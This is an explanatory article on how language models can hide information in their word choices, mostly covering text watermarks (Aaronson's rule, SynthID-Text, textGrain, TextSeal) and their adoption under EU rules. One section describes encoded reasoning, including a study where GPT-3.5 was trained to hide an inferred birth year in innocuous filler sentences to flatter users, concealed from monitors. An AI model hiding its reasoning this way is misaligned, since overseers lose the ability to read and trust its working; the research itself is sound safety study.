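# Could an AI system hide its own outputs or reasoning in text that only its creators can decode?

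## What would count as text that only an AI's creators can decode?

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something ordinary, so that only the intended reader suspects it is there. Herodotus describes an ancient example, in which a warning about Xerxes' plans reached the Greeks under the wax of a writing tablet. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also be used for steganography. They produce fluent, ordinary text by making a random choice at every step, and anyone who can steer those choices can hide a message in the text.

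The company that runs a model might hide information in its text, and so might a stranger with a copy of the model on a laptop. Training might also leave the model itself with a private code that nobody designed. The phrase "only its creators can decode" fits the company's case quite well but the model's case badly, and the two cases are easy to confuse.

### Where the room is

A language model produces text in tokens. A token is usually a word or part of a word, but it can also be a punctuation mark, and a GPT model has about 100,000 of them. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token. Separate software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A token with a probability of 0.3 is picked about three times in ten. The software adds the chosen token to the end of the text, the model computes new probabilities for the longer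 text, and the cycle repeats until the software picks a token that means "stop".

In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a talk from November 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says that at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the neural network produces the token probabilities and the company's server does the sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature zero, the server always picks the most likely token.

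Text can carry a hidden message only where more than one wording would do. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) contrasts two unfinished sentences. After "2 + 2 =" the next token is 4, so the sum can't carry a message unless someone gets it wrong. After "The weather was cold and..." the next word might be "grey" or "overcast", and few readers would care which. If two friends have agreed that "grey" means yes and "overcast" means no, the weather sentence can pass an answer between them without anyone else noticing.

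Entropy measures, in bits, how much free choice a piece of text contains. If the possible next tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all of them. An even choice between "grey" and "overcast" has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among four equally likely words has 2, and a certainty has 0. Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Norelli and Bronstein (2025), in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, give the example of a sentence about the Gallic wars that breaks off after "Gaius Julius". A good model gives "Caesar" a probability of more than 95%. At 95%, if a single other token has the remaining 5%, the entropy is about 0.29 bits. That leaves a little room to hide information, but using it will sometimes mean writing something odd.

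Each choice between two equally likely options adds one bit and doubles the number of possible texts, so twenty such choices allow about a million versions of the same paragraph. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, a blog post from August 2026, Aaronson describes nearly every chatbot answer as one sample from a huge number of possible answers that are about equally good.

People who hide data in pictures met the same limit long ago. Anderson and Petitcolas explain in *On The Limits of Steganography* (1998) that some programs skip the pixels in large areas of flat colour and along sharp edges, because a changed pixel would show there. The limit also appears in theory. In *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), Hopper, Langford and von Ahn prove that secure hiding is possible under standard cryptographic assumptions, but only for a channel in which every possible continuation always has a probability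 below one half.

### Secret keys and pseudorandom functions

The two friends' code is weak because anyone who learns that "grey" means yes can read all their mail. Careful cryptographers assume that the enemy knows the method, a principle Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883. Secrecy must then depend entirely on the key, a random string that only some people have.

A pseudorandom function is a calculation that takes the key and some input, such as the last few words of a text, and returns a number. Anyone with the key can repeat the calculation and get the same numbers, which look random to everyone else.

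Hopper and colleagues define "looks random" precisely, using a guessing game. A tester gets a sealed box and can feed it inputs and read the answers. The tester must guess whether the box holds the function, with a key picked at random, or a table of truly random answers. The tester's advantage is the difference between the probability of guessing "function" when the box holds the function and the probability of guessing "function" when it holds the table. The function counts as pseudorandom if no tester with a realistic amount of computing time can get more than a negligible advantage.

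Computers, including those that run chatbots, get most of their random numbers from a calculation that starts from a number called a seed. In an example from the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), the weather sentence always gets "overcast" with seed 42 and "grey" with seed 99. To mark its text, a company uses the secret key and the preceding tokens to set the seed. Readers still see "grey" in one place and "overcast" in another, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match those the key would have produced.

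Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the digits of pi replace the dice. No player would notice a difference, but someone who knew about pi could check the moves afterwards. The comparison is good except that pi is public, so the only secret is the starting digit. A patient opponent could try a great many starting digits, but a proper key is far too long to find by trial and error.

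### Encryption, steganography, watermarks and encoded reasoning

Encryption scrambles a message but leaves the scrambled version in plain view, which can reveal that a secret message exists. Anderson and Petitcolas mention a British police force that found enciphering its radio traffic was not enough, because criminals could detect encrypted traffic nearby and reacted to it.

Steganography hides the fact that there is a message. Norelli and Bronstein turned a paragraph accusing Julius Caesar of tyranny into a recipe for roast boar with mint sauce that has the same number of tokens. Anyone with the key can recover the original paragraph exactly. The recipe is the cover text, and the paragraph about Caesar is the payload. The recipe includes a nonsense ingredient, "garlic herb crêotes", which could make a careful reader suspicious. Steganography fails if an adversary detects a hidden message,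 even if they can't read it. Christian Cachin, a cryptographer at the University of Bern, says in Quanta Magazine's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media* that a sender whose hidden message is detectable "has lost the game".

A watermark is a hidden pattern that carries almost no information. The one Anthropic is putting into Claude's text indicates only that Claude was probably involved in producing the text at some point, and it contains nothing about the user or the conversation. A watermark's existence doesn't have to be secret, and Anthropic announced this one. Anderson and Petitcolas distinguish steganography, which an opponent defeats by detecting it, from marking, which an opponent defeats by removing the mark or making it useless as evidence.

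In encoded reasoning, a model hides its own working. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read those steps to monitor the model. A model that encoded its reasoning would still use the written steps to reach its answer, but their surface meaning would conceal their purpose. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, built a small example with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. They trained it to give political answers that would please the user, whose politics it had to infer from the user's year of birth and whether the user liked the president who won when the user was a certain age. The model had to calculate the election year, and it did poorly when it had to answer at once. So the researchers taught it to open with one of 18 stock sentences, one for each possible year. For example,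 "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand" stood for 1972. The sentence would look like filler to a user, but it recorded the year, a little over four bits of information, and this helped the model choose answers that pleased the user more accurately.

Papers on this subject define their terms differently. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, use "encoded reasoning" for reasoning that is illegible but not disguised as innocent text, and "steganographic reasoning" for the disguised kind. The usage to keep in mind is Roger and Greenblatt's older one, in which "encoded reasoning" means the disguised kind. Schulz and colleagues also set aside chains of thought that misdescribe how a model got its answer. Those are a problem too, but they contain no second layer of meaning to decode. They report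 that, as of September 2026, nobody had observed the disguised kind in a production model.

### The prisoners' problem

Modern research on hidden messages goes back to a story that the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons told in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden reads every letter and will put them both in solitary confinement if he finds anything that looks like a code. Encryption therefore won't help them. They need letters that read like ordinary letters and a key that they have managed to share.

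The prison was a "ruse", as Anderson and Petitcolas put it, to interest academics in an arms-control problem that was still classified. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) explains that in 1978 the United States was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The system's messages would carry digital signatures, which prove mathematically that a message is genuine. These signatures turned out to leave room for a couple of hidden bits that no inspector could detect. Even a small leak could matter, because ten bits are enough to identify one silo in a thousand.

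With language models, the warden is whoever reads the output, which may be a user, a safety team or a second program that checks the first. A company that watermarks its text plays both prisoners, since it puts the mark in and later looks for it. In encoded reasoning, the model plays both prisoners because it encodes information early in its answer and uses it a few lines later, and the company may well be the warden.

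### Who are "the creators"?

In the watermarking scheme that Aaronson designed at OpenAI, the company holds the secret key, which is used at the sampling step. He describes the scheme as "a sort of wrapper" over the neural network that changes nothing inside it, so the model never receives the key. A chatbot therefore can't tell whether a passage bears its maker's watermark any better than the person asking can, unless somebody has connected it to the detector. The detector can work without the model. In lecture notes from MIT (2026), the marking and detection programs share a private key, and only the marking program has access to the model's probabilities.

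Norelli and Bronstein imagine a firm that hides an uncensored answer inside a polite, compliant one and lets the customer unpack it at home with a free model. This case best fits the description "only its creators can decode", although the firm can give the key to anyone it likes. Their method also runs on an ordinary laptop with a small open model, and then the user has a key that neither the model's developer nor the model has.

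A code that a model picked up in training would be in the probabilities themselves, which the model computes before sampling. Setting the temperature to zero leaves a sampling key nothing to work with, but it would not disturb such a code. Roger and Greenblatt ran several of their test schemes for hiding messages at temperature zero. The code would be somewhere in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The company stores those weights, but that alone would leave it far from able to read the code. Roger and Greenblatt could read theirs because they had written it.

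It may be uncertain whether a text contains a code at all. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) quote an oddly worded passage from the chain of thought of o3, an OpenAI model, and say it is unclear whether the wording is harmless or an attempt at encoded reasoning. Odd wording can be a by-product of training, and a well-hidden message may look ordinary.

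Any claim of hidden text therefore raises three separate questions: whether there is a hidden message, what it means, and who can read it. For the o3 passage, the first question is still unanswered. The warden needs to answer only the first, since he can punish the prisoners without learning their plan. Claude's watermark carries a very short message, and who can read it depends on whom Anthropic allows to use its detector. That group includes some enterprise customers checking their own output.

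Anwar and colleagues base their definition of hidden text entirely on the third question. They take two readers of similar ability, one who knows the code and one who doesn't, give both the same text and measure how much it helps each with some task. Suppose a page of a model's reasoning contains hidden hints for a set of difficult programming tests. The reader who knows the code will pass far more tests with the page than without it, and the other reader will gain much less. The suspected model can serve as the reader who knows the code, so an investigator can look for this difference without first working out the code.

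## How does a secret key leave a pattern in a model's choice of words?

A watermark relies on a secret key, which lets its holder calculate a number for every word in a text. As it generates text, the company's software follows a rule that tends to pick words with high numbers. A detector later recalculates the numbers for the finished text and tests whether they are higher than expected by chance.

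A pseudorandom function computes the numbers from the key, the candidate token and the last few tokens before it, called the "window". The window remains in the finished text, so the detector can repeat the calculation without the user's prompt or the model's probabilities. In a comment under his August 2026 post, Aaronson says that avoiding the need for the prompt and probabilities was the main technical problem his scheme solved.

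On AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI risk, Aaronson and the host, Daniel Filan, discuss how long the window should be. Without a window, each word's number would be fixed, and the model would keep overusing the same words. With a window of 500 tokens, a 20-token excerpt would be too short to test, and changing one word would spoil the numbers for the next 500. Aaronson's team at OpenAI settled on five tokens, the candidate and the four before it. If an editor might change one word in every K, he suggests making the window as long as possible while keeping it shorter than K, because a longer window makes the pattern harder to notice.

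### Red and green words

The simplest rule makes some words more likely than they would be under the model alone. Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known version in 2023, and *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (2024) summarizes it briefly. At every step, the software uses the key and the window to split the whole vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It multiplies the probability of each green token by a fixed factor, e^δ, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With δ = 2, the factor is about 7.4. The lists change with the window, so the word "grey" may be on the green list in one sentence and on the red list in the next.

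The detector counts green tokens. If the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, and G of the T tokens in a text are green, the detector calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a surplus that arises by luck. Unmarked text has a z near 0, and about one such text in 30,000 has a z above 4.

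Suppose a text consists of 200 choices between two equally likely words, half the vocabulary is green, and δ = 2. Half the time the two words are on different lists, and the green one then has an 88% chance of being chosen. The rest of the time both words are on the same list, so the rule changes nothing. About 138 of the 200 tokens will be green, and z will be about 5.4.

This method distorts the model's word probabilities. In the sentence about Gaius Julius, "Caesar" has a probability of 95% and the only alternative has 5%. When "Caesar" is red and the alternative is green, the alternative's probability jumps to 28%. Averaged over all possible red and green lists, it is nearly 10%, about double the original. A smaller δ distorts the probabilities less but also leaves a weaker pattern. According to *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models*, well-chosen settings can give a strong watermark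 with very little loss of quality, but some loss is unavoidable with this method.

### Aaronson's rule

Aaronson had worked out a rule without this cost in the autumn of 2022. At each step, the key and the window give every candidate token i a number rᵢ between 0 and 1. The model gives the same token a probability pᵢ. The software then picks the token with the largest value of

rᵢ^(1/pᵢ)

Suppose "grey" and "overcast" each have a probability of 0.5, and the key gives them the numbers 0.62 and 0.81. Both exponents are 2, so the larger number wins and the software writes "overcast". Now suppose "grey" has a probability of 0.9 and "overcast" 0.1. The value for "grey" is 0.62 to the power 1.11, or about 0.59, and the value for "overcast" is 0.81 to the power 10, or about 0.12, so "grey" wins. An unlikely word needs a number very close to 1 to win, which for "overcast" here means about 0.95.

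The rule gives each token exactly the chance the model intended, and the proof is short. Suppose token i has the number r. It wins if every other token j has a number below r^(pⱼ/pᵢ). The numbers look uniformly random to anyone without the key, so the probability of that, for a single rival, is r^(pⱼ/pᵢ) itself. The software compares token i with all its rivals, whose probabilities add up to 1 − pᵢ, so the probability of beating all of them is the product, r^((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ). Averaging this over all values of r from 0 to 1 gives

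∫ r^((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ) dr = 1 / ((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ + 1) = pᵢ

So a token that the model wanted 30% of the time still appears 30% of the time.

*TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes the same rule as a race. Each candidate runs at speed pᵢ down a lane of random length −ln rᵢ, and the software writes whichever finishes first. Likely words run faster, but an unlikely word can still win if its lane is very short. Most papers call the rule Gumbel-max sampling, because it gives the same result as adding ln pᵢ to −ln(−ln rᵢ), which follows a Gumbel distribution, and choosing the candidate with the largest total.

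### The score of a 200-token text

The detector can't recover the probabilities, but it can recalculate r for every token that appears in the text. It then adds up

−ln(1 − r)

over all of them. An r of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the score, 0.9 adds 2.3 and 0.99 adds 4.6, so numbers close to 1 count heavily.

In unmarked text the writer chose the words without the key, so r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The score averages exactly 1 per token, with a standard deviation of 1. In marked text the average depends on how much choice the model had. For an even choice between two words, the software picks the word with the larger random number, and the average score is 1.5. In general, when a token with a probability of 1 in k is chosen, its average score is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/k. That gives about 2.1 for one of four equal options, and 1 for a token that was certain to be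 chosen, the same as in unmarked text.

If a text has 200 tokens, each a choice between two equally likely options, it scores 300 on average when marked and 200 when unmarked. The standard deviation for unmarked text is √200, or about 14, so the gap is seven standard deviations. About one unmarked text in three billion would reach 300. If the company wants a false positive rate of 1%, it can set the threshold at about 234, and hardly any marked texts will fall below it.

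Suppose instead that only 40 of the 200 tokens are free and the context determines the other 160. On average, the free tokens add 60 to the score and the rest add 160, for a total of 220. That is 1.4 standard deviations above the unmarked average of 200, and about one unmarked text in twelve scores at least that high. With the threshold still at 234, the detector would catch about one marked text in six.

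A longer text helps, but slowly. The surplus grows in proportion to the length and the noise in proportion to its square root. With a fifth as much free choice per token, a text must be 25 times as long, or 5,000 tokens, to get back to seven standard deviations. Aaronson proved a general version of this, which he describes on AXRP. If h is the average entropy per token and α is the error probability that the company will accept, the number of tokens needed grows like

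(1/h²) × log(1/α)

Cutting the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million therefore only doubles the required length, while halving the entropy h quadruples it. In his November 2022 lecture, Aaronson said that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal from the prototype, which the OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner had built.

*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the signal that holds even when the choices are uneven. On average, a marked text of T tokens scores at least T plus (π²/6 − 1) times its entropy, measured with natural logarithms. Each bit of entropy therefore adds at least about 0.45 to the score. The even two-way choice has one bit of entropy and adds 0.5, only slightly more than this minimum.

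### Short, factual and code-like text

A detector will therefore often have to return an inconclusive result. A list of the first 200 prime numbers, an example Aaronson gives on AXRP, leaves the model almost nothing to choose except the spacing. Anthropic gives the example of a user asking Claude to correct only the grammar of a text. The model then chooses only a handful of words, which may be too few to reveal a watermark. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's own watermark is much harder to detect in mathematics than in psychology.

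Researchers disagree about how well watermarking works in code. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) treats code as a standard example of a low-entropy task in which watermarking is particularly difficult. Anthropic also expects a weaker watermark in code, mainly in places such as comments. Aaronson told a reader of his blog that most code should have plenty of entropy, because a programmer can choose variable names and spacing and can write a+b or b+a. But the watermark depends on the entropy in the model's probabilities. Even if a variable has six good names, the key has little effect on the choice when the model gives one of them a 98% probability. Aaronson is probably right about long programs, where small amounts of entropy add up, and Tsur and colleagues are probably right about short ones.

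A better detector can recover some of the lost signal. In the example with 40 free tokens, the 160 forced ones contribute only noise. If the detector could ignore them, it would compare 60 with 40, and the standard deviation would be 6.3. The gap would then be 3.2 standard deviations instead of 1.4. TextSeal, a watermark from Meta, approximates this. A second language model estimates the entropy at each position, and the detector multiplies each token's score by a weight between 0.1 and 1, which is highest where the entropy is highest. With perfect estimates, the gap in the example would be 3.1 standard deviations. Real estimates will be worse because the second model reads the text without the prompt.

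Mixed documents cause a similar problem. If someone pastes a marked passage of 200 even choices into an essay of 1,800 human-written tokens, the whole essay scores about 2,100 against an expected 2,000, with a standard deviation of 45. The surplus of 100, which would be overwhelming in the passage alone, is now barely more than two standard deviations. TextSeal's detector therefore searches for stretches of text with unusually high scores. Sander and colleagues report that it still finds marked passages with confidence when they make up only a tenth of the document, while tests on the whole document fail.

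### What "distortion-free" means

A watermark is distortion-free if every token keeps the probability the model gave it, averaged over all possible keys. Aaronson's rule is distortion-free, but the red-green list isn't. A distortion-free watermark doesn't reduce quality for a reader who sees only one answer. Meta tested this with TextSeal by having people make 6,000 side-by-side comparisons of marked and unmarked answers in five languages, and found no perceptible difference. The model also stayed about as accurate across 12 benchmarks.

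But the definition averages over keys, and a company doesn't change its key for every answer. With one fixed key, Aaronson's rule always gives the same answer to the same prompt, because the probabilities and the numbers are the same each time. If a user asks a chatbot for a poem, the poem will be as good as an unmarked one would have been, but pressing "regenerate" will produce the same poem again.

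The same thing can happen within a single answer. If a window of tokens appears twice, the candidates get the same numbers both times, so the software tends to pick the same next word. That word can make the next window repeat too, and the text may get stuck in a loop. Researchers therefore distinguish a weaker and a stronger sense of "distortion-free". A method is "single-token" distortion-free if each token has the right probability given the text before it. It is "single-sequence" distortion-free if each complete answer also has the right probability. Repeated windows break this stronger property.

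Software can fix the problem within one answer by keeping a list of the windows that have already occurred. It applies the watermark the first time a window appears and samples normally after that. Sander and colleagues left this fix out of most of their tests of TextSeal because windows of three or more tokens seldom repeat in their data. In their later paper on TextSeal2, they note that windows repeat often in code and in long chains of reasoning, so the fix matters more there. Detectors also score each combination of window and token only once, because a repeated phrase would otherwise count as new evidence each time.

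The list of windows doesn't prevent the identical poems. One possible remedy is to use two keys. At each step, TextSeal's software picks one of them at random and applies Aaronson's rule with it. Each step then has up to two possible next tokens, so a few dozen steps allow an enormous number of different answers. The detector has no record of which key the software used, so it averages the scores under both.

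Sander and colleagues explain in *TextSeal2* why this weakens the evidence. With an even coin flip between the keys, only one of the two scores for each token carries any signal. For an even two-way choice, averaging 1.5 with 1 gives 1.25, so the surplus is half as large. The noise also shrinks, because the average of two independent scores varies less than a single score, but only by a factor of √2. For the text of 200 even choices, the comparison becomes 250 against 200 with a standard deviation of 10, so the gap is five standard deviations instead of seven.

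### SynthID-Text and its tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text keeps some ordinary randomness in the sampling. The 2024 *Nature* paper *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* introduced the method, and Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude. SynthID-Text chooses words through a knockout tournament between candidates.

The software combines the key with the last few tokens to make a seed. It uses the seed to give every token in the vocabulary a row of random bits, one for each round of the tournament. Then it draws a set of candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities, allowing repeats, and pairs them off. In the first round, a candidate whose first bit is 1 beats a candidate whose first bit is 0, and a coin toss settles any tie. The second round compares the winners' second bits, and so on until one candidate is left, which becomes the next token.

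For example, the four candidates for the weather sentence might be "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "windy". Suppose only "overcast" has 1 as its first bit. It beats the first "grey", while the second "grey" ties with "windy" and loses the coin toss. If the second bit is 0 for "overcast" and 1 for "windy", "windy" wins and becomes the next word in the sentence.

A tournament of 30 rounds would need more than a billion candidates, but the software doesn't have to draw them. It can calculate the effect of each round directly. If a token has probability p and bit g, and all the tokens whose bit is 1 have a total probability of q, then after one round the token's probability is

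p × (1 + g − q)

When "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely and only "overcast" has a 1, its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Another key would be just as likely to lower it to 0.25. Over all keys, g and q both average one half, so the bracket averages 1 and the token keeps its original probability. The tournament is therefore distortion-free in the single-token sense.

The detector recalculates the bits for every token in the text and averages them. About half of the bits are 1s in unmarked text, and more than half are in marked text. A match leaves evidence only if the two candidates are different words. If both are "Caesar", "Caesar" wins whatever its bit is. When the model is choosing between two equally likely words, the candidates differ half the time, and the winner's first bit is a 1 in 62.5% of cases instead of 50%. Each later round adds less evidence because the earlier rounds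 have already narrowed the choice, so a detector can give the early rounds more weight.

The same prompt can still lead to different answers under one key, because the coin tosses and the draw of candidates are new each time.

### textGrain and its entropy budget

OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, in October 2026 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. textGrain lets its designers set how much of each word choice depends on the key. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, describe it as combining the randomness of red-green lists with the unchanged probabilities of Aaronson's rule.

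At each step, the key and the window sort the vocabulary into B blocks, much as they would sort it into red and green lists. They also fill a table of B rows and m columns with Gumbel numbers, and they select one of the columns. The software adds up the model's probabilities within each block. It then looks for a way to spread those block probabilities over the columns, written π(b, j) for block b and column j. Each row of π must add up to the probability of its block, and each column must add up to 1/m. Among all the tables that satisfy this, the software wants the one that puts the most probability where the Gumbel numbers are high, subject to a limit:

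D(π) ≤ β × H

Here H is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, and D(π) is how much information the column gives about the block. The entropy budget β is between 0 and 1. At β = 0 the column gives no information, and the software samples as if there were no watermark. Higher values give the key more influence. Once it has π, the software uses the selected column to draw a block at random, then draws a token from that block in proportion to the model's probabilities.

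For example, suppose there are two columns and two blocks, one containing "grey" and the other "overcast", each with a probability of 50%, so that H is 1 bit. If β is one half, the budget lets the column give at most half a bit of information about the word, which allows a split of about 89% to 11%. One column favours "grey" and the other favours "overcast", and the Gumbel numbers determine which column favours which word. The two columns are equally likely, so each word still has a probability of 50% overall. But the key-holder can predict the word correctly 89% of the time, and a user who regenerates the answer still has an 11% chance of seeing the other word.

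For each token, the detector finds the block that contains it, looks up that block's Gumbel number in the selected column, and converts it to a number Y between 0 and 1. It then adds up −ln(1 − Y) over the text, as in Aaronson's scheme. Unmarked text again scores 1 per token on average.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee ask whether this simple sum is the best that a detector can do. They consider texts of growing length n in which editing leaves the mark on only a share n^(−a) of the tokens, so that a larger a means heavier editing. The model also becomes more certain of its words, with the chance of anything other than its top choice shrinking like n^(−b). They prove that if textGrain uses a fixed number of columns, as it does by default, and β doesn't shrink as the text gets longer, then detection becomes reliable for long texts when

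a + b < 1/2

and that beyond this boundary no detector works, however clever. For Aaronson's rule the condition is 2a + b < 1, which covers more cases. When b is 0 the two conditions are the same, so textGrain loses nothing in freely worded text, even under heavy editing. The difference appears when the model is nearly certain of every word. In an unedited text with b = 0.6, for example, the best detector for Aaronson's rule eventually succeeds, and every detector for textGrain fails. For a text of 10,000 tokens, b = 0.6 would mean that the model's top choice has a probability of about 99.6% at every step.

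The practical disadvantage is smaller than the paper's title suggests. The simple sum also fails for Aaronson's rule once a + b exceeds 1/2, so a company using that rule would need a more sophisticated detector to benefit from the extra cases. For textGrain, the simple sum already reaches the limit. The theorems describe what happens as texts grow ever longer, so they don't give a detection rate for a 300-word answer.

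Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee trace the difficulty of detecting textGrain to its limited number of columns rather than its entropy budget. They construct a toy method that gives up the same amount of entropy and remains detectable where textGrain is not. More cases become detectable if the number of columns grows with the length of the text and the budget is generous, though more columns also require more computation for every token. The simple sum of token scores misses these new cases, because the evidence is concentrated in a few very high scores and the sum dilutes them. Even with a fixed number of columns, the probability of missing a marked text falls more slowly with the sum than it could. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee propose another test that uses the same token scores and is optimal in all of these cases.

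### The price of variety

All these designs are subject to a limit that Sander and colleagues prove in *TextSeal2*. A distortion-free watermark can't produce more evidence per token than the entropy it removes from the choice of word. The evidence is strongest when the key completely determines the word, but then the answer never varies. If the key has no influence, the answers vary freely and there is nothing to detect. A design can also produce less evidence than the limit allows, as TextSeal does by using a coin flip.

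TextSeal2 wastes less. It merges the two keys into one set of numbers before the race begins and then blends those numbers with fresh noise, using a method from an earlier watermark called AutoMark. If R is the number that the keys give a token and η is the noise, drawn from a bell curve, the token enters the race with

Φ(ρ × Φ⁻¹(R) + √(1 − ρ²) × η)

where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a number between 0 and 1. The result is still uniformly random, so the race still gives every token its proper probability. At ρ = 1 there is no noise and the method is Aaronson's rule. At ρ = 0 there is only noise and no watermark. In between, ρ does the job of textGrain's β, without a table to work out at each step. The detector scores every token under the merged key, so it no longer has to average a useful score with a useless one.

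Meta compared the methods on answers of 200 tokens from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model. It adjusted the methods so that their answers were equally varied, and set the false positive rate at one in a thousand. It repeated the test with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a chatbot. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them together and replaces the ones it rejects. The replacements are a problem for a watermark because they come from different probabilities. They made up about a third of the text in Meta's experiments.

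| Method | Marked answers detected, ordinary sampling | Marked answers detected, speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |
| AutoMark | 91% | 60% |
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |

With ordinary sampling, the top four are within the margin of error of each other, so a company could choose among them on other grounds. The differences under speculative decoding are large, but Meta ran the comparison and designed the winner. OpenAI has a method for combining textGrain with speculative decoding. In Meta's test, it raised textGrain's figure to 84%, but the large model accepted fewer drafts, and each round produced about 5% fewer tokens.

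### From the sampler into the weights

All of these methods need the wrapper around the neural network. On AXRP in 2023, Aaronson said he didn't know how to get the same effect by changing the model's weights. Training can produce some of the effect indirectly. When Sander and colleagues trained a second model on text that carried TextSeal's watermark, the second model's own writing contained a detectable trace of it. The second model never had the key. It learned from text in which some word sequences were slightly more common than they would have been without the watermark, and it reproduced some of that preference in its own probabilities. Meta presents this as a way to catch competitors who train on a model's output without permission. A model can therefore also carry a pattern that it can't read and that its own developer may not know about.

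## Which chatbots already mark their text this way, and how well does it work?

Google has watermarked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024, and Anthropic began doing the same with Claude in August 2026. OpenAI followed in October with a watermark for ChatGPT that is on by default only in the European Union. Judging by OpenAI's figures, detection seems to work fairly well on a few hundred words of unedited prose and much worse on mathematics or edited text. Most people can't use the detectors.

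### Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT

Google's watermark is SynthID-Text, the tournament method. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a developer asked whether the text that other companies' programs get from Gemini through its API is watermarked, because of the new EU rules. Someone replied that it wasn't, then checked with the team and posted a correction saying that it is, as is text from AI Studio and Antigravity, two of Google's tools for developers.

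Google has also released the code for SynthID-Text. It is part of Transformers, a popular software library for running language models (Hamamoto, 2026, *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand*). The SynthID-Text detector classifies text as watermarked, not watermarked or uncertain. Anyone can use the code to mark an open model's text with their own key, but the code can't recognize Gemini's text without Google's key. Nobody can force a watermark on people who run a downloaded model themselves, because they choose the sampling software.

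Anthropic uses its own version of SynthID-Text. On 14 August 2026 the company said that future models would have the watermark, but it has since added the mark to many older ones. Its help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, which is updated during the rollout, lists 19 models with text watermarks, from Claude Fable 5.2 back to Claude Opus 3. The mark appears in the Claude apps, the API and the programming tool Claude Code. Customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft also get marked text from nearly all of these models.

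The watermark applies worldwide, although the law behind it is European. Anthropic says it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the mark to one region. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that users can't turn the watermark off.

Six older models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, are an exception. Their text may not reliably carry the mark if a developer changes the temperature or either of two related settings, top_p and top_k, which restrict the model to its more likely tokens. Most people who chat with Claude never change these settings, but a company that builds a writing tool on Sonnet 4.5 and lowers the temperature may publish text that the detector can't recognize.

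OpenAI had developed a text watermark by 2024 but held it back, partly because rewriting or translation could defeat it and partly because it might stigmatize people who use ChatGPT to help them write in a second language (OpenAI, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online*, 2024). Its current watermark, textGrain, has a narrower rollout than Claude's. On 5 October 2026 OpenAI said it would mark text from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex for eligible EU users on all plans "over the coming weeks". API customers anywhere in the world can turn the watermark on for selected models, but it is off by default. According to Rijo, OpenAI wanted to learn from this regional start before deciding on a wider rollout.

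Hamamoto checked again on 6 November and could not confirm that the rollout of the mark had reached individual ChatGPT users. Hamamoto also found no statement from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that its chatbot Grok marks text, though xAI could be doing so without announcing it.

### The European rules

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide systems for generating text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that a machine can recognize it as artificial. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible" (the Act, quoted in Verfassungsblog, 2026, a blog on constitutional law). Hamamoto reads the Act as allowing a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the rule.

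The Act doesn't require a watermark in the choice of words. A company could, for instance, attach a signed note to a file or keep a record of everything its model writes. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (May 2026) sorts the available techniques into five groups, one of which is watermarking. But a note attached to a file is lost when someone copies a paragraph into an email, and a record of every answer would seriously threaten privacy. A watermark is copied along with the words, and the company can detect it without storing anyone's conversations.

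On 10 June 2026, independent experts completed a more specific guide for companies, a Code of Practice on marking AI-generated content, working with more than 100 participants from industry, universities and civil society. Signing is voluntary, but the Act applies to companies whether or not they sign. The main benefit is legal certainty. If the Commission approves the Code, regulators will presume that companies following it comply with Article 50(2), while other companies will have to justify their own methods. About 190 organizations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

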